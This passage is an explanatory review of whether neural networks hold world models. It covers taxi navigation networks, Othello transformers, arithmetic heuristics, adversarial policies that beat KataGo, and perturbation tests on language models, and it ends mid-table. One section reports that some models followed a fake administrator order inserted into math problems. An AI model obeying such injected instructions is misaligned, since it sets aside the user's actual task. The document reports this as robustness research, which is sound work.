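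To find out how the network represents an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged its activations over many visits to that intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave them a direction in the network's 1,600-dimensional activation space. On new rides, they inferred the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, they identified 99.6% of the intersections correctly at least 90% of the time, and the worst one 78% of the time.

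To check that the network uses this position, the researchers swapped one intersection's pattern for another's in all 24,877 suitable scenes, an edit they call teleportation. Teleportation raised the average probability of the move that would be right at the new intersection from 10% to 57%. For 94% of the intersections tested, the network chose that move in more than half of the scenes.

A street map also has to record which intersections each street connects, and the researchers tested for this in two ways. In the steering test, they inserted an intersection's direction into an artificial prompt, added a move such as "north", and measured which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one probe for each of the eight moves to predict where that move would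 lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

The evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for intersections. As a smaller random-walk network trained, its top-five score on the steering test fell from 59% to 32%, while the accuracy of its street probes rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a high steering score as good evidence that a network represents streets, but don't treat a low score as evidence that it doesn't. Like a behavioural test, a test of a network's internals can fail for reasons other than a missing representation.

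The network also has a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the success rate on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94% to 23%. So a network with a good street map can still fail to reach its destination if it lacks the direction to it.

### Why intersections interfere with one another

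The taxi network represents over 4,500 intersections in a space with 1,600 dimensions, which can contain only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other. It therefore stores the intersections as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks and found evidence connecting it with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. In the taxi network, about 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation between intersections, and the angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48°.

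Overlap usually does little harm because the taxi is in only one place at a time. Suppose it is at intersection T, and let w be the strength of the activations along T's direction. Another intersection, W, has a direction at an angle θ to T's. Because of the overlap, the activations along W's direction have a strength of w cos θ + n, where n is any other activity that happens to point that way. W becomes stronger than T when

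n > w(1 − cos θ).

At 48°, cos θ is about 0.67. Beckmann and colleagues raised w to 509 when they repaired weak signals. At that value, W takes over only if n exceeds about 170. If w falls to 244, W takes over at an n of about 80.

Intersections with the same legal moves also tend to have similar directions, a pattern the researchers call affordance packing. If the network confuses two such intersections, the move it chooses is probably legal at both.

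### From a long ride to an illegal turn

The trips used to draw the strange map of Manhattan began much further from their destinations than the training trips did. A network trained on random walks also takes indirect routes, so after 60 moves it may still have 20 or more left. Such positions were rare, but they accounted for 57% of the trips that left the street map when Beckmann and colleagues generated similar trips.

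In these positions, the signal for the taxi's true intersection becomes much weaker. The network seems to have learned to weaken it when the destination is far away. Replacing only the destination, from a nearby one to a distant one, lowered the signal in 87% of cases. The researchers don't know what purpose this serves. Other activity in the network can then make the signal for a wrong intersection the strongest, and the network favours the moves that are legal there. If the chosen move is illegal at the true intersection, the taxi leaves the road.

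Most of these mix-ups are harmless, either because the two intersections allow the same moves or because the network recovers. It computes its position partly from its positions over the last few moves, and 68% of the time it had the right intersection again within five moves.

In just over half of the illegal turns, the activity for a wrong intersection had become the strongest. In another 24%, the activity for the right intersection was still the strongest, but weaker activity for others promoted an illegal move. A further 16% came late in trips, when a signal to give up and stop had become active and the position signal was unusually noisy.

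Interventions support this explanation. When the researchers weakened the position signal in healthy states and added noise, the network made illegal turns. In cases where a similar intersection had taken over, removing the noise from the state just before an illegal turn cut the probability of an illegal move by 80%.

The detour and compression tests caused the same problem. A single forced move didn't noticeably weaken the position signal. But the adversarial test repeatedly pushes the taxi away from its destination, so 32% of the positions in that test came at least 40 moves into a trip with at least 20 moves left, compared with 0.4% in training.

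For the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. In every pair, the network's activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes, but 94 pairs still failed the test because the network lost track of its position later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved only the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. For this network, the score reflects the difficulty of the remaining trip more than whether the network can tell that two routes end in the same place.

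### What the repair restored

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection to the activations after every move.

| Measure | Without repair | With repair | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Trips completed with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
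| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The detour score without repair is higher than the 51% in Vafa and colleagues' own test.

More than a quarter of the detour trips still fail after the repair. Some of these failures probably have little to do with the map. In a separate run without the repair, about 11% of detour trips ended because the network stopped at the wrong place. The repair also left the noise in place and acted at only one layer. Still, nobody has shown that position errors explain all the remaining failures.

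The edit also gives the network information that it would normally have to work out. The improvement therefore shows that the network can use its map better when it has a strong signal for the right position, but not that it could have found that position unaided. Applying the same edit to the network trained on shortest paths would have been a useful control. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more long trips that are still far from their destination. If they are right, the failures should become rarer even if the map hardly changes.

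### Failures that did go with a poor map

The networks trained on efficient routes look very different inside.

| Training routes | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Streets recovered by probes | Trips completed with 75% adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
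| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

For the first two networks, the conclusion Vafa and colleagues drew from behaviour seems right. The 12.7% figure, however, depends on the method of reading. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. But edits that used the probe's directions to "teleport" the taxi worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits that used the averages. The network therefore contains more information about the taxi's position than the table suggests, but seems to make little use of it.

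Baumgartner, Spens and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in GPT-2 networks trained to navigate grids. A network trained on random exploration developed a map-like representation, while one trained on goal-directed routes learned a fundamentally different method.

The smaller random-walk network shows what happens between these extremes. Beckmann and colleagues tested it repeatedly during training.

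| Training step | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Detour trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 97.6% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 99.6% | 77.0% |

Early in training, frequent detour failures were good evidence that the network could not yet tell intersections apart. Between the last two rows, the success rate rose by 17.5 percentage points, although the network could already distinguish nearly all the intersections. A network that often loses its position will also score badly on the middle column, so that column doesn't measure only the map.

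A failure is therefore stronger evidence against a map when a network with a good map would rarely fail. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to resemble the large random-walk one, which fails 37% of these detour trips, or the shortest-path one, which fails all of them. After one failed trip, the probability that it resembles the random-walk network is 0.37 / (0.37 + 1), or 27%, so the failure is a weak basis for saying that the network has no map. After a hundred trips, the researcher could easily tell which of the two it resembles, but only because someone had already looked inside both networks.

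Vafa and colleagues could accept all these measurements and still say that the random-walk network has not recovered the map. They define recovery only by a network's outputs, so a network that makes illegal turns on long trips does not meet their definition, whatever its activations contain. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) repeats the definition in its discussion of earlier work. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the new findings as of early October 2026.

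By that definition, failure shows that the network hasn't recovered the map, but not why. The reason may not matter to someone who only wants reliable directions, but it matters to an engineer, because a network with a bad map probably needs training on more varied routes, while one that loses its position may need more practice on long trips. Vafa and colleagues also went beyond their definition when they used their control with random errors to rule out the possibility that the network had a good map with a few mistakes, and the new findings count against that conclusion.

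### Go programs that lose with the exact rules

The best programs for the board game Go are a cleaner example, because nobody has to search their activations for the rules. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, receives the whole board at every move. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) notes that its play therefore doesn't get worse as a game goes on, whereas language models have more trouble tracking the position as the list of moves grows. KataGo chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Ordinary program code applies the exact rules to produce each new position, and a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.

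*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to exploit KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, but they lost to human amateurs. According to *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), they win by creating circular patterns on the board. Broadly, KataGo ends up with a large ring of stones and doesn't react to the danger until its opponent is about to capture the ring.

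KataGo's model of the rules and the board is exact, so the fault must lie in the network's evaluation of positions or in the search, which can examine only a small share of the continuations and relies on the network to choose them. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about these attacks, suggested that the collapse is too many moves away for the network to detect. If so, the network may rate the crucial moves so low that the search almost never tries them.

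The network on its own may incorrectly represent which groups are safe, and that representation may be part of a world model of Go. But the program as a whole correctly represents the state and how every move changes it, and it uses this information to choose its moves. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the lost games that the program lacks a model of the rules.

Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new versions of the circular attack. FAR.AI, which did much of this work, reports in *Beyond the Board* that a new attacker won 65% of its games against a defended KataGo that used 4,096 search steps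 per move, and 27% when KataGo used 65,536. Deeper search helps, as one would expect if KataGo's rules are right and its evaluation of positions is wrong.

FAR.AI's website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs that lose to circular attacks, so the weakness is not specific to KataGo. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited these attacks as a known weakness of KataGo. As of October 2026, no published defence appears to have held up.

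### Representations that a model holds but doesn't use

A model can also fail because it doesn't apply what it represents to the task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in a given context if it is present but has no effect on the response. They gave language models long lists of words produced by a random walk on a hidden grid, with a different, unrelated word in each square. As the list grew, the models' activations came to mirror the grid, with words from neighbouring squares represented similarly.

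The models then had to name a word that could come next. Four open-weight models, from Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 families, did this reliably when the list formed the start of their own reply. They struggled when the same list was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply. Their activations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, the model saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4×4 grid, the open-weight models answered correctly about 40% of the time. When Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored over 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The activations for the words in the examples also reflected the grid less accurately than those for the same words in the original list.

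GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost every problem when it was given the coordinates. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Whether these models lacked a world model depends on whether a representation has to be used to count as one. Lepori and colleagues hold that it does, so a grid that plays no part in the answer isn't a world model for that task. On this view, the failure does show that something is missing, but it is the use of the information rather than the information itself, which suggests a different remedy. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) raises the same possibility for systems that follow written directions using a camera, and reports that editing activations helped such a system recover in unfamiliar real-world settings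 without retraining.

However, a failure may still mean that a world model is missing, even when a probe can read the state of the world from the network's activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes sequences of chess moves designed to make a network play an illegal move. If the network had only misread the board, its illegal move should be legal on the board that a probe reads from its activations. For networks trained only to predict the next move, this was true of 14% to 39% of the illegal moves in one type of attack. In the remaining cases, the network may represent the board but fail to use it, or the probe may read something that never affected the network's moves. Deciding between these explanations would require an intervention like the one on the taxi network.

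### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Similarly, someone who knows how to do long multiplication may get 4,738 × 296 wrong in their head because working memory is limited, but will usually get it right on paper. The people who could draw the virtual maze but missed its shortcut are similar. On this view, the random-walk network has the competence to navigate Manhattan, but its performance drops on long trips.

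If a defender can blame every failure on performance, no test can count against a world model. To make this explanation convincing, the defender should identify what interferes, predict when failures will occur, and show that removing the interference makes them rarer. Beckmann and colleagues do the first two for the random-walk network and partly achieve the third.

The same defence doesn't work for the shortest-path network. When the researchers supplied a new position by teleportation, it chose the right move in only 27% of scenes, compared with at least 82% for the random-walk networks. Losing track of the taxi therefore doesn't explain all of its errors.

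## Does passing a perturbation test show that a world model is present?

Passing a perturbation test may not show that a world model is present. A transformer trained on random games of Othello passes the detour test almost perfectly, and probes can read the board from its activations, which suggests a world model. But researchers who examined its neurons found hundreds of small rules, each tied to a few squares, and no general procedure for playing the game.

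### The game and the network

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The enclosed discs then change colour.

For example, suppose Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 lies between two black ones and turns black. White has only E4 left and can play C4, C6 or E6, each of which turns one black disc white. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

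In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares that start empty. They trained a second network of the same design on about 112,000 championship games.

On new random games, the first network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The championship network's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time on new championship games, and an untrained network's was illegal 93.29% of the time.

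Li and colleagues also checked whether the network had memorised games. They trained a network on 20 million games that never began with C5. C5 is one of Black's four possible opening moves, so excluding it removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. The network can't have memorised the excluded games, although it may have seen some of the same boards through other openings.

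### The board in the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. More flexible probes misclassified 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% when applied to an untrained network.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers edited its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most likely moves. Counting both illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when its activations were not edited. The researchers had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers tended to restore the original colour.

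In half of the 2,000 test cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach. The network's predictions matched these boards even better than the reachable ones, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, because rules that link familiar sequences of moves to the next move could hardly explain accurate predictions for unreachable boards.

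Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler form of the representation. They trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move, and the probes were up to 99.6% accurate. With these labels, the same capture rule applies to both players. They could also change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a vector to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors per board.

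But the network doesn't always work out the board before the moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, a large share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Edits to the board still changed the predictions in the second half of the game, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

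Other networks also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

### Detours that resemble the training data

Vafa and colleagues tested both 2022 networks with the same random and adversarial detours they used on the taxi networks. The table shows the share of games that remained valid.

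| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship network, random detours | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship network, adversarial detours | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random-game network, random detours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random-game network, adversarial detours | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

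A full game has about 60 moves, so at a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of games have no detour. The championship network completed slightly more than that, so it must have completed a few games with detours. At a rate of 10%, a game has about six detours, and the network almost always failed.

The network's perfect score without detours is also weaker evidence of a world model, because the undisturbed games probably stayed close to lines that experts often play. The score does show that illegal moves were rare in those games, since a network that chose one 5% of the time would complete only about 5% of 60-move games.

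A detour is hardly a perturbation for the network trained on random games, just as it is for the random-walk taxi network. Replacing a tenth of the moves in a random legal game with other random legal moves produces another random legal game, so passing the test mainly confirms what was already clear from the 0.01% error rate.

Varied training data can therefore make a network robust without giving it a compact method. Comparing the two Othello networks doesn't prove that variety was the cause, because the successful one also trained on almost 180 times as many games. But the noisy taxi network had plenty of data and still failed, which suggests that quantity alone is not enough.

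The compression test, which checks whether a network treats two move sequences that lead to the same state alike, is more informative. The random-game network scored 0.98 and the championship network 0.00. This fits the probe results, in which even the best probes misclassified about six squares per board (9.4%) in the championship network and about one in the random-game network.

### Hundreds of local rules

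Neither the probes nor the detours show how the network computes the board, or how it gets from the board to the legal moves. In 2024, researchers tried to reverse-engineer both steps in the random-game network. Their best guess, in an interim report, was that the network uses a large collection of independent rules.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right, because the move may well have captured discs along the row. But the rule can also apply when the move captured discs in a different direction. Later layers usually correct such mistakes.

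For the second step, the 2024 group looked for neurons that detect the patterns making a move legal. A pattern consists of an empty square, a line of one or more opposing discs next to it, and a disc of the player's own colour at the end. A corner square has 18 patterns, because the line can run in three directions and contain from one to six opposing discs, and the whole board has 1,036 patterns.

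Each neuron's score was its F1, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the neuron's activations that occur when one of its patterns is present, and R is the share of boards with one of its patterns on which the neuron is active. In a sample of 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99 for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 alone (counting from 0) covered 75.2% of all patterns. When the threshold was lowered to 0.9 and a neuron's patterns no longer had to make the same move legal, coverage rose to 90.6%.

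These percentages slightly understate the coverage because the total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are never empty. Without those patterns, the two figures rise to about 81% and 98%.

Each of the neurons also affects the network's predictions, but only slightly. When the group switched off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while other moves hardly changed. Switching off pattern neurons in the final layer raised the probability by 15 points, so these neurons seem to lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have raised too much.

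Other neurons respond to the number of moves played so far. This can help predict legal moves because edge and corner moves are rarely legal early in the game. But the rule for legal moves doesn't depend on the move number, so these neurons fit the usual idea of a heuristic better than the pattern neurons do.

The group said it could not rule out a single, succinct algorithm working alongside the rules. Later work has made the account more precise but has not settled whether there is such an algorithm.

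Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to each neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees barely affected the network's accuracy, but deleting the neurons reduced it sharply.

Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore affect the model's predictions for the patterns that their trees describe, but in most positions something else keeps the probability from falling that far. They conclude that they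 are missing other mechanisms.

Another researcher found evidence against a stricter version of the account, in which individual neurons handle captures of a certain length and direction that end at a certain square. For each move, the researcher switched off every neuron except those whose rule applied. If this version were right, the remaining neurons should still have flipped the correct discs. In the early layers, leaving those neurons on worked no better than switching all of them off. The result counts only against that set of rules, and the researcher warned that the code might contain a bug.

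Results from the same project suggest that the network also copies the colour of each square from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those that flipped the square. This method is more general than a rule about A4. Ignoring empty squares, a rough version of it correctly predicted 82% of the colours that the copying step produced.

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) studied a network trained on a 6×6 board and broke each layer's activity into thousands of simpler features. Short rules described 58.1% of the features in layer 0 almost perfectly, but only 1.8% in layer 5. Singh and colleagues found the clearest rules in layers 5 and 6 of the larger network. The methods are too different for a direct comparison, and some of Zhang's features may follow rules that were not among the candidates.

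### Do the rules replace the board or compute it?

The local rules could mean that the network has no world model, because enough rules can cover the whole game without one. Or the rules could be how the network computes and uses a representation of the board.

The evidence favours the second reading for the step from the board to the legal moves. A pattern neuron responds to conditions such as "C1 is empty, D1 is theirs and E1 is mine", which are facts about the board, not about the order of moves. The rule can't replace a representation of the board, because it needs one as input. This explains why editing a single disc changes the predicted moves so reliably. The clearest exception is the endgame, where the network seems to identify some moves before it has finished computing the state of the board.

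A move in Othello is legal exactly when the square is empty and at least one of the patterns for that square is present. A network whose pattern neurons detected every pattern perfectly would therefore contain the exact rule for legal moves, written out case by case.

The case that the network models how the board changes is weaker. The rule about A4 is only a good heuristic, and the network seems to combine many like it. It represents the state accurately, but its information about captures is scattered over many neurons. Whether that counts as a world model depends partly on how compact a model has to be.

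The difference would matter if Othello's rules changed to forbid diagonal captures. A programmer whose code checks eight directions could delete four of them. But 364 of the 1,036 patterns are diagonal, so the network would have to stop responding to all of those and also change its rules for flipping discs. The detour test can't reveal this weakness because every replacement move follows the ordinary rules.

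### Sixty moves in eight layers

Another argument is that a transformer could hardly track the board in any other way. A person following a game keeps one board in mind and updates it after each move, which takes up to 60 steps, each starting from the result of the previous one.

A transformer can't reuse its results like this, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the board after move 20 is complete in layer 5, the calculation for move 21 can't use it before layer 6, and the calculation for move 22 can't use the next board before layer 7, the last layer. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would require as many layers as the longest game has moves.

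The network must therefore process all the earlier moves at once, before it has a finished board for any of them. A natural way to do this is to use rules that are usually right and have later layers correct their errors.

A similar argument applies to the pattern neurons. An ordinary program can run the same check on one square after another, but a layer processes the whole board at once, so even a network with a general check for captures would need a copy of it for each place on the board. Programmers sometimes do the same when they replace a loop with a long list of separate instructions.

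If this argument is right, finding many local rules is little evidence either way about whether the network has a world model, since any transformer of this depth that tracked the board would probably contain them. But nobody has proved the argument. Vafa and colleagues cite a proof that transformers with few layers can in theory represent any finite automaton, so a small number of layers doesn't rule out an exact method. That proof doesn't show that a network of this size could do so for Othello, which has far more possible boards than the network has weights.

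The network's size may also have made it more likely to learn separate rules. It has 25 million weights, far more than Othello seems to need, and the 2024 group pointed out that a network of the same size can learn chess. They suggested training smaller networks to see whether those learn more compact methods.

### Sums without column addition

Arithmetic is a useful second case because a compact method, column addition, certainly exists. Nikankin and colleagues argue that a finite set of heuristics can cover every legal move in Othello, but that no heuristic is likely to work for every possible sum.

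They studied four language models with between 6 and 70 billion weights. To measure how much a component matters when its activity on 21 + 17 replaces its activity on 226 − 68, they calculated

E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ],

where P is the probability of an answer before the replacement and P\* the probability afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03. E is then ½ (2 + 1) = 1.5, so the component has a large effect.

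When the researchers held everything else in Llama3-8B at its average activity, the components they had selected accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these sums. Some neurons respond to a range of numbers, some to numbers that share a remainder (such as all even numbers), and some to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units.

Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy dropped from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted the type's pattern, and by less on other sums. The model still solved most of the sums that fitted the pattern because neurons of several other types also supported the right answer. In the Pythia model, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular sum brought accuracy close to zero. This happened even early in training, so the heuristics didn't seem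 to replace an earlier, more general method.

The heuristics also help to explain the mistakes. The sums the model got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics, on average, than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. This comparison used only 50 sums of each kind.

A tester who tried new sums in the same range would find that the model usually solves problems it hasn't memorised, and might wrongly conclude that it uses a general method. Longer numbers would be a better test, because column addition works for any number of digits, while a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 48,000. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in a single token. They warn that models which process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

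Later studies have found more order in how language models do arithmetic than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents causal evidence that separate groups of neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read a whole number as one token. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and use this representation to add.

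*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the field into researchers who find algorithms and those who find heuristics, and tries to connect their results. Both groups may be describing parts of the same mechanism. For instance, numbers with the same last digit could line up along a helix, and a neuron could use this alignment to respond to all numbers that end in 8.

Small networks trained on a single task can learn a compact method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. Their sum is 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, so the answer is 3. On one circle, neighbouring answers get almost the same score, so the network combines several circles, each with a different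 angle per unit. Unlike Llama3-8B, it uses the same procedure for every pair of numbers, but a tester who saw only correct answers to new sums could not tell which method had produced them.

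## How do current language models and learned simulators respond to perturbation?

The taxi and Othello networks each learned one small domain, and researchers could examine their internals. Researchers also perturb much larger systems, but they usually see only the outputs. A lower score after a change may mean that the system lacks a world model, but it may instead have misperceived the input, misread the instruction or faced a harder problem. Recent studies differ in which of these other explanations they rule out.

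### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) is a much-cited test of this kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 variants from each template. They reported that accuracy dropped consistently across 25 language models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a separate test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

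Changing the numbers in a problem stops a model from succeeding by recalling a stored answer. But a drop in performance supports the conclusion only if it is larger than chance would produce and the variants are no harder than the originals.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The 5,000 variants provide less evidence than 5,000 independent questions would, because they come from 100 templates and a model that struggles with one variant will often struggle with the other 49 from the same template. The comparison also depends on the 100 originals. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each of them, its score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so a three-point drop could easily be luck. The agreement between models is weaker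 evidence than it sounds, because they all answered the same originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, every model's score would tend to drop.

The variants do contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed otherwise. To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues estimated the probability p of a correct answer from

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + cγ,

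where a is different for each template, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question. A question with the numbers 5, 20 and 100 has a γ of 4, and changing 20 to 200 raises it to 5. With γ in the equation, b was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For those models, a harder problem is a sufficient explanation.

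The original prompt included eight worked examples, whose solutions Długosz and colleagues rewrote in four ways. Two of these versions had the model write a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of the new prompts. That is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason about such problems, though the analysis could have missed small drops because it used only 100 templates.

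All these models are now old. Nobody appears to have published GSM-Symbolic scores for the frontier models of 2026, but researchers have evaluated newer models on other tests based on the same 100 problems.

### Rewording, distraction and impossible questions

Golsefid altered those problems in seven ways for the August 2026 study that introduced the collapse point. The four models were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, none of which was a frontier model by then. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, weighted toward larger changes to the text.

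| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling errors and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Inessential background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Contradictory instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
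| Unanswerable question | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

Golsefid's irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points but barely changed the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The large effect of an extra clause in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how stronger models respond, although Golsefid's sentences differed from the earlier clauses.

The first five kinds of change keep the numbers and the answer the same. GSM8K is public, so a model could have memorised a problem, recognised the reworded version and given the stored answer. The steady scores show that the stronger models don't depend on exact wording, but they don't rule out memorisation.

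The contradictory instructions have five levels of force, from a mild suggestion to a fake order from an administrator. Only the most forceful ones pushed o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 80% of their normal accuracy, while GPT-4o mini fell below that threshold at the second level. A model that obeys a fake order may still be able to solve the problem, so the test mainly shows which instruction the model follows.

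The models rejected 92–95% of the unanswerable questions that lacked essential information and 78–90% of those based on fabricated evidence. They did worse on questions about facts nobody can know yet (36–74%) and about invented entities (33–67%). When the premise was impossible, Phi-4-mini objected 47% of the time and the other three models only 7–8%.

The models may have answered questions with impossible premises because the arithmetic still works. For example, one can calculate how long it would take to walk to the Moon at 5 km/h, and a schoolteacher might accept the result. The prompt's request for a numerical answer is a less likely reason, because the models declined under the same prompt when information was missing. A model that answers the Moon question may still represent the fact that nobody can walk there. The tester could check by asking separately whether the journey is possible.

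### Conversations with one detail changed

In *PRAGWORLD*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to conversations about who put what where, then asked yes-or-no questions about them. In one conversation, a speaker says that Noah didn't leave oranges in the garage, and in the altered version the speaker says that he did. Other changes swap two objects, alter a quantity or replace "all" with "some".

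The ten models were GPT-3.5 and nine small open ones, all well behind the frontier by 2026. The table shows results for five of them on the hand-written conversations. In the last column, a conversation counts as correct only if the model answered the original and every altered version correctly.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Every version correct (%) |
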